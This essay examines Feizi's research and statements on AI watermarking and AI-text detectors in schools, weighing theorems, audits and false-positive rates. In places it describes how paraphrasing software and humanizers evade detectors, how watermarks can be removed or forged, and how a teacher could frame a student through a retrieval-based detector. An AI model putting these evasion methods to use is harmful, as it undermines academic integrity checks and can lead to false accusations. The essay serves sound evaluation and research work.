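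In the Commission's study on text, Puccetti cites neither of the Feizi papers that NIST used, but also finds that watermarks can be removed and forged. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Generative AI and watermarking* also reports "strong technical limitations and drawbacks". Several research groups had published similar findings by then, so an official document with findings like Feizi's is not necessarily based on his work.

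The order of events doesn't show that Feizi had influence either. The companies made their commitments before his image paper appeared. The commitments came four months after his group's paper on text and left text out, but the White House gave no reason for the omission, and text was already known to be difficult to mark. The Wired interview came out before Biden signed his order, but Biden still promoted watermarking. Feizi had access to lawmakers when he testified to the House task force in 2024, but his testimony doesn't show that they followed his advice.

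Opponents of the EU rule made a case much like Feizi's. In July 2024, the Center for Data Innovation argued in *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep* that policymakers were overestimating the technology, and pointed to research on how easily people could remove watermarks from images. The EU kept the marking requirement. There is no evidence that Feizi's papers or interviews changed a law, a company commitment or the code of practice. US officials and experts advising the EU used his findings about how watermarks fail, but still recommended watermarks as one measure among several.

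## AI-text detectors in schools

In June 2023, Feizi proposed that any AI detector schools use on students should wrongly flag no more than 0.01 per cent of human writing, or one text in 10,000. He told The Washington Post, in *Detecting AI May Be Impossible. That’s a Big Problem For Teachers*, that a fair test would use real student essays on different topics and in different styles, and would report errors for each subgroup as well as overall. He was also concerned that detectors were more likely to flag students who speak English as a second language.

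Feizi said that reaching 0.01 per cent was "impossible" at that point and would get harder as language models improved. He concluded that schools should "basically embrace" AI and help students learn from it, rather than police their use of it.

The number of essays involved helps explain such a low limit. Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism software to schools, had run its AI detector on more than 38 million student essays since April. If students had written all of them without AI, a false positive rate of 1 per cent would have wrongly flagged 380,000 essays. Feizi's limit of 0.01 per cent would have reduced that to 3,800.

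Each student's risk of a false flag also grows with every essay checked. If errors are random, someone who writes 100 essays during a degree has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false flag at an error rate of 1 per cent, and a 1 per cent chance at Feizi's limit. But errors may not be random. If a detector reacts to a particular writing style, it will flag fewer students, but the same ones repeatedly.

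Testers would need about 30,000 human-written texts to show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is within the 0.01 per cent limit, even if the detector flagged none of them. To show the same for each subgroup, they would need about 30,000 texts from that subgroup.

Feizi defended the limit by saying that nobody would accept a self-driving car that crashed 1 per cent of the time. The comparison works if a school treats a flag as final, but less well if a teacher looks at the student's drafts first, because the teacher can dismiss a false flag, while nobody can undo a crash.

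### The theorem about text

Feizi's pessimism about future detectors rests partly on a theorem that his group published in March 2023, some months before its similar result for image watermarks. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much AI and human writing differ. It is the largest gap between how often any given kind of text appears in AI writing and how often it appears in human writing. If 60 per cent of AI essays have some combination of features and 40 per cent of human essays do, TV is at least 0.2. TV is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

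The proof uses the fact that the share of AI texts a detector flags can't exceed the share of human texts it flags by more than TV. Applying this limit at every detector setting and computing the area under the resulting curve gives the formula. If TV is 0.2, the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.68. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of about 0.55.

A detector can always reach a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent by flagging less text, but the theorem limits how much AI writing it can catch at that rate. The limit is about 20 per cent if the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing is 0.2, and about 95 per cent if TV is 0.95.

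How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on the TV between AI and student essays, which Sadasivan and colleagues accept is extremely hard to estimate for real text. Feizi told the Post that AI and human writing were converging, but his group's evidence for this came from two small experiments. One used an artificial language with sequences of three tokens. The other compared four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with human web text, after sorting the tokens into just five groups. Larger models came closer to the target text in both experiments. However, this sorting discards most of the information a detector could use, so the second experiment can only underestimate the true distance. Modern chatbots also go through further training to answer in a particular helpful style, which may make their writing easier to recognise.

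Furong Huang, a colleague of Feizi's at Maryland, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same mathematics. Her group's reply, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi et al., 2023), shows that small differences between human and AI text add up over longer or more numerous samples. The number of independent samples a detector needs grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it. In one experiment, a simple detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages from the same source instead of one.

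The two results are compatible. The total variation distance (TV) in the first theorem can refer to whole essays, and it is normally larger for an essay than for a sentence. In the University of Maryland's *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?* (2023), Feizi said that in theory one can "never reliably say" whether a person or an AI wrote a random sentence. That is plausible for many sentences, but it doesn't follow that one can never reliably tell who wrote a 2,000-word essay.

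Huang's argument also has limits in a classroom. Her group's main example was a social media account with many posts, whereas a teacher often has a single essay to judge. The sentences in an essay are not independent because they share a topic, and the group's second theorem shows that such dependence increases the amount of text needed. Combining a term's essays would help only if the student had written them all in the same way, so a student who used AI once would be hard to catch with this method.

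### Paraphrasing

Feizi's claim that students can easily evade detectors relies on experiments, not on the theorem. Sadasivan and colleagues put 1,000 AI-written news passages through paraphrasing software. The AUROC of DetectGPT, which looks for statistical traces of a model's word choices, fell from 0.965 to 0.598. Paraphrasing had much less effect on a detector that OpenAI had trained on examples of human and AI text. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human texts, it still caught about 92 per cent of the paraphrased passages, and 80 per cent when the attacker could try ten paraphrases of each passage and keep the most successful.

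Feizi told the University of Maryland that paraphrasing made "even the best detector we have" no better than a coin flip. The current version of the paper supports that for some detectors but not for the best one. Huang's group found a drop of about 15 per cent after paraphrasing, and its detector still improved as the text got longer.

Sadasivan and colleagues also describe how a malicious teacher could frame a student. Some proposed detectors search a database of everything a chatbot has written. The teacher could ask the chatbot to paraphrase the student's essay, which would put a near copy in the database. The detector would then label the student's original as AI-written. This type of attack succeeded every time in the group's tests.

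### The 6.8 per cent figure

Feizi told the New York Times that "current detectors are not ready to be used in practice in schools", as quoted in Stephen Goforth's *Current AI Detectors are Not Ready*. The newspaper reported that a dozen detectors in a Maryland study wrongly flagged human writing about 6.8 per cent of the time on average. In May 2025, Feizi said on CBS that detectors were often unreliable and called for caution in high-stakes cases, according to TRAILS's *Feizi Interviewed by CBS on AI Text Detectors* (2025).

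The 6.8 per cent figure probably comes from *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025), which tested twelve detectors on 300 human texts. The detectors' false positive rates averaged 6.89 per cent but varied widely. LLMDet, a research tool, had a rate of 23.8 per cent, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, had a rate of 7.5 per cent. Pangram, also commercial, flagged none of the texts.

The true average may be about twice as high. GPTZero's 7.5 per cent would be 22.5 texts out of 300, which is impossible, and several other rates have the same problem. All of them fit whole numbers out of 600, the number of human and AI texts combined. If Saha and Feizi divided by 600, the rate among human texts was 15 per cent for GPTZero, nearly 14 per cent on average, and still 0 for Pangram.

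Even so, the study is a poor guide to how detectors would perform in schools. Saha and Feizi set the detectors' thresholds themselves, choosing whichever score gave the highest overall accuracy on their texts. That method gives a missed AI essay and a false accusation equal weight, which is far from Feizi's view. For GPTZero, it meant counting a text as AI-written if it scored just 0.03 out of 1. The human texts were blog posts, emails, news stories, game reviews, abstracts of scientific papers and TED talks. The study included no real student essays, although Feizi had asked in 2023 for tests on them.

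The paper was mainly about human writing that AI had polished. Five language models edited the texts to varying degrees, producing about 14,700 versions. When OpenAI's GPT-4o made only minimal changes, individual detectors flagged between 10 and 75 per cent of the results. After "extremely minor" edits by Llama 2, an older model, ZeroGPT flagged 32 per cent, Pangram 43 per cent and GPTZero 65 per cent. Some detectors could not distinguish light editing from heavy editing. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, flagged about 10 per cent of texts whether the model was told to change 1 per cent of the words or 75 per cent.

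A school's rules determine whether these flags are errors. AI did alter the texts, so a school that bans all AI help could call the flags correct, but one that allows help with grammar would be accusing students who had followed its rules. Fortune (2025) describes a Carnegie Mellon University student who wrote an assignment in his native language and translated it with DeepL. He did not realise that the tool had also changed his wording, and a detector flagged the result.

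### Has any detector reached 0.01 per cent?

The best commercial detectors have done much better in tests by other researchers. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago audit, tested detectors on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of them as AI-written, Originality.ai flagged 0.1 per cent and GPTZero flagged 0.7 per cent. An older open-source detector flagged 95 per cent, so a school's choice of detector matters a great deal.

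Later tests covered other kinds of writing. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 texts from a standard collection for testing detectors. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues' *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) used abstracts of academic papers, including 306 from 2013 to 2015. Isley, Gaebler and Goel's *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) came closest to what Feizi had asked for. It used real essays that applicants to a US master's programme had submitted from 2020 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release.

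| Test | Human texts | Pangram's false positives | GPTZero's false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 mixed passages | 0% | 0.7% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 mixed texts | 0% | 0% |
| Epoch AI | 495 blog, fiction and science passages | 0% | 0% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 academic abstracts | 0% | 0% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | 0.0–0.1% a year | 0.1–0.3% a year |

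None of these results shows that a detector meets Feizi's limit. Pangram made no errors in the first four tests or in Saha and Feizi's, but those five tests included only about 3,300 human texts in total. Even if they had all tested the same version of Pangram, it could have a true error rate of 0.09 per cent and still make no errors on that many texts. Jabarian and Imas also report that Pangram caught about 99 per cent of AI passages from most models with the false positive rate capped at 0.01 per cent. But their test could not measure a rate that low, because a single error in a sample of 1,992 is 0.05 per cent.

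The admissions essays suggest that Pangram exceeds Feizi's limit. It flagged at least one essay from about 0.3 per cent of applicants in those years. Each applicant submitted about five essays, so it flagged at least about 0.06 per cent of essays, roughly six times the limit. GPTZero's rate was at least ten times the limit, even when Isley and colleagues counted only its high-confidence verdicts. The rates rose when they also counted essays that the detectors labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing, with Pangram flagging at least one essay from 11.9 per cent of applicants in 2022.

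Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken English tests, more often than others. This is evidence against Feizi's 2023 concern about students with English as a second language, at least for this detector and these applicants. Earlier research had found such a bias in other detectors, and OpenAI held back a detection tool partly for that reason, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Do AI Detectors Work?*.

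The only published false-positive rate below Feizi's limit comes from a vendor, Pangram. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives the company's rate on academic essays as 0.004 per cent, or one in 25,000. Results on the admissions essays were worse, though the two sets of essays may differ.

A detector can exceed Feizi's limit on false positives and still be right almost every time it flags an essay. Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, 300 of them written by AI, and a detector catches 270 of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 700. On average, it would wrongly flag fewer than one essay for every 270 it flagged correctly. At the same error rate, 38 million honest essays would produce 38,000 false flags. Feizi's standard gives priority to the students who are wrongly flagged, even if nearly all flags are correct.

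Feizi's claim that detectors are easy to evade has held up better than the average error rate he gave for them. Epoch AI found that three detectors caught nearly all AI text written from a simple prompt, which suggests that ordinary chatbot prose is still far from human writing. When the AI had five samples of an author's work to imitate, the detectors missed 10 to 18 per cent of the imitations. On scientific writing, they missed 24 to 29 per cent.

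Humanizers, programs that disguise AI text, can be more effective. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero caught fewer than 4 per cent of AI rewrites after one humanizer had altered them. Yet the detectors flagged 38 to 80 per cent of human abstracts that AI had refined, so an honest student who used AI to improve their prose could be more likely to be flagged than a cheat who used a humanizer. However, the instructions for refining the abstracts allowed the AI to do more than correct grammar. Jabarian and Imas, who tested a different humanizer, found that Pangram still caught nearly all longer AI passages.

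### What schools do with a flag

None of these tests included Turnitin's detector. The company sells it only to institutions, so Feizi couldn't test it in 2023, and Turnitin later declined to let Bloomberg Businessweek test it. Responding to Feizi's findings, a Turnitin spokeswoman told the Post that the company's detector was "minimally similar" to the ones he had studied. Feizi answered that Turnitin should publish its full accuracy results and let independent researchers examine the software.

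Turnitin said it wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of documents in which it found more than 20 per cent AI writing. Its error rate for individual sentences was 4 per cent. It gave no rate for documents below 20 per cent, but began labelling those scores as less reliable. According to Pangram, a later Turnitin white paper put the rate for academic writing at 0.51 per cent, about 50 times Feizi's limit.

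Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, also told Education Week (2024) that a flag "is not definitive proof" and that teachers should use it alongside other signals to start a conversation. This is a reasonable answer to Feizi if teachers follow the advice, but some don't. *A new headache for honest students* (Holtermann, 2025) describes a University of Houston-Downtown student who got a zero on an assignment worth 15 per cent of her final grade after a detector flagged it. Her document's editing history showed she had drafted and revised it over two days.

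Some universities have stopped using Turnitin's detector. Vanderbilt turned it off in 2023, noting that it would have wrongly flagged hundreds of student papers in a year. Vanderbilt's reasoning agrees with Feizi's argument about large numbers but doesn't depend on his research. In January 2026, a New York court ruled in favour of a student whom Adelphi University had accused of using AI. The ruling concerned Adelphi's treatment of the student, not detectors' error rates. Karr and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame also advise against using a score as the only evidence of misconduct, but they base this on their own experiment. NIST's 2024 report cites Feizi's text paper, but the report isn't guidance for schools.

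Price is unlikely to be the deciding factor. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram charges about 2 cents a passage on average, and GPTZero about 6 cents. At those rates, checking 38 million texts would cost roughly $0.9 million to $2.2 million, though universities may negotiate different terms.

Teachers still form their own suspicions when a school gives up detectors. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied did not screen essays with detectors. When five of its admissions staff tried to pick out AI-written essays, they achieved an AUROC of 0.70, measured against GPTZero's classifications. GPTZero classified about a third of the essays they thought were probably AI-written as human. The staff also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers allowed for quality. A school that follows Feizi's advice on detectors therefore also needs a rule against penalising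 students on suspicion alone.

Feizi's advice to embrace AI is a separate matter from detectors' error rates, which can't show what students ought to learn. Isley and colleagues point out that AI improves essays but makes them a weaker indicator of the writer's unaided ability. A school that wants to assess that ability could drop its detector and have students write in class.
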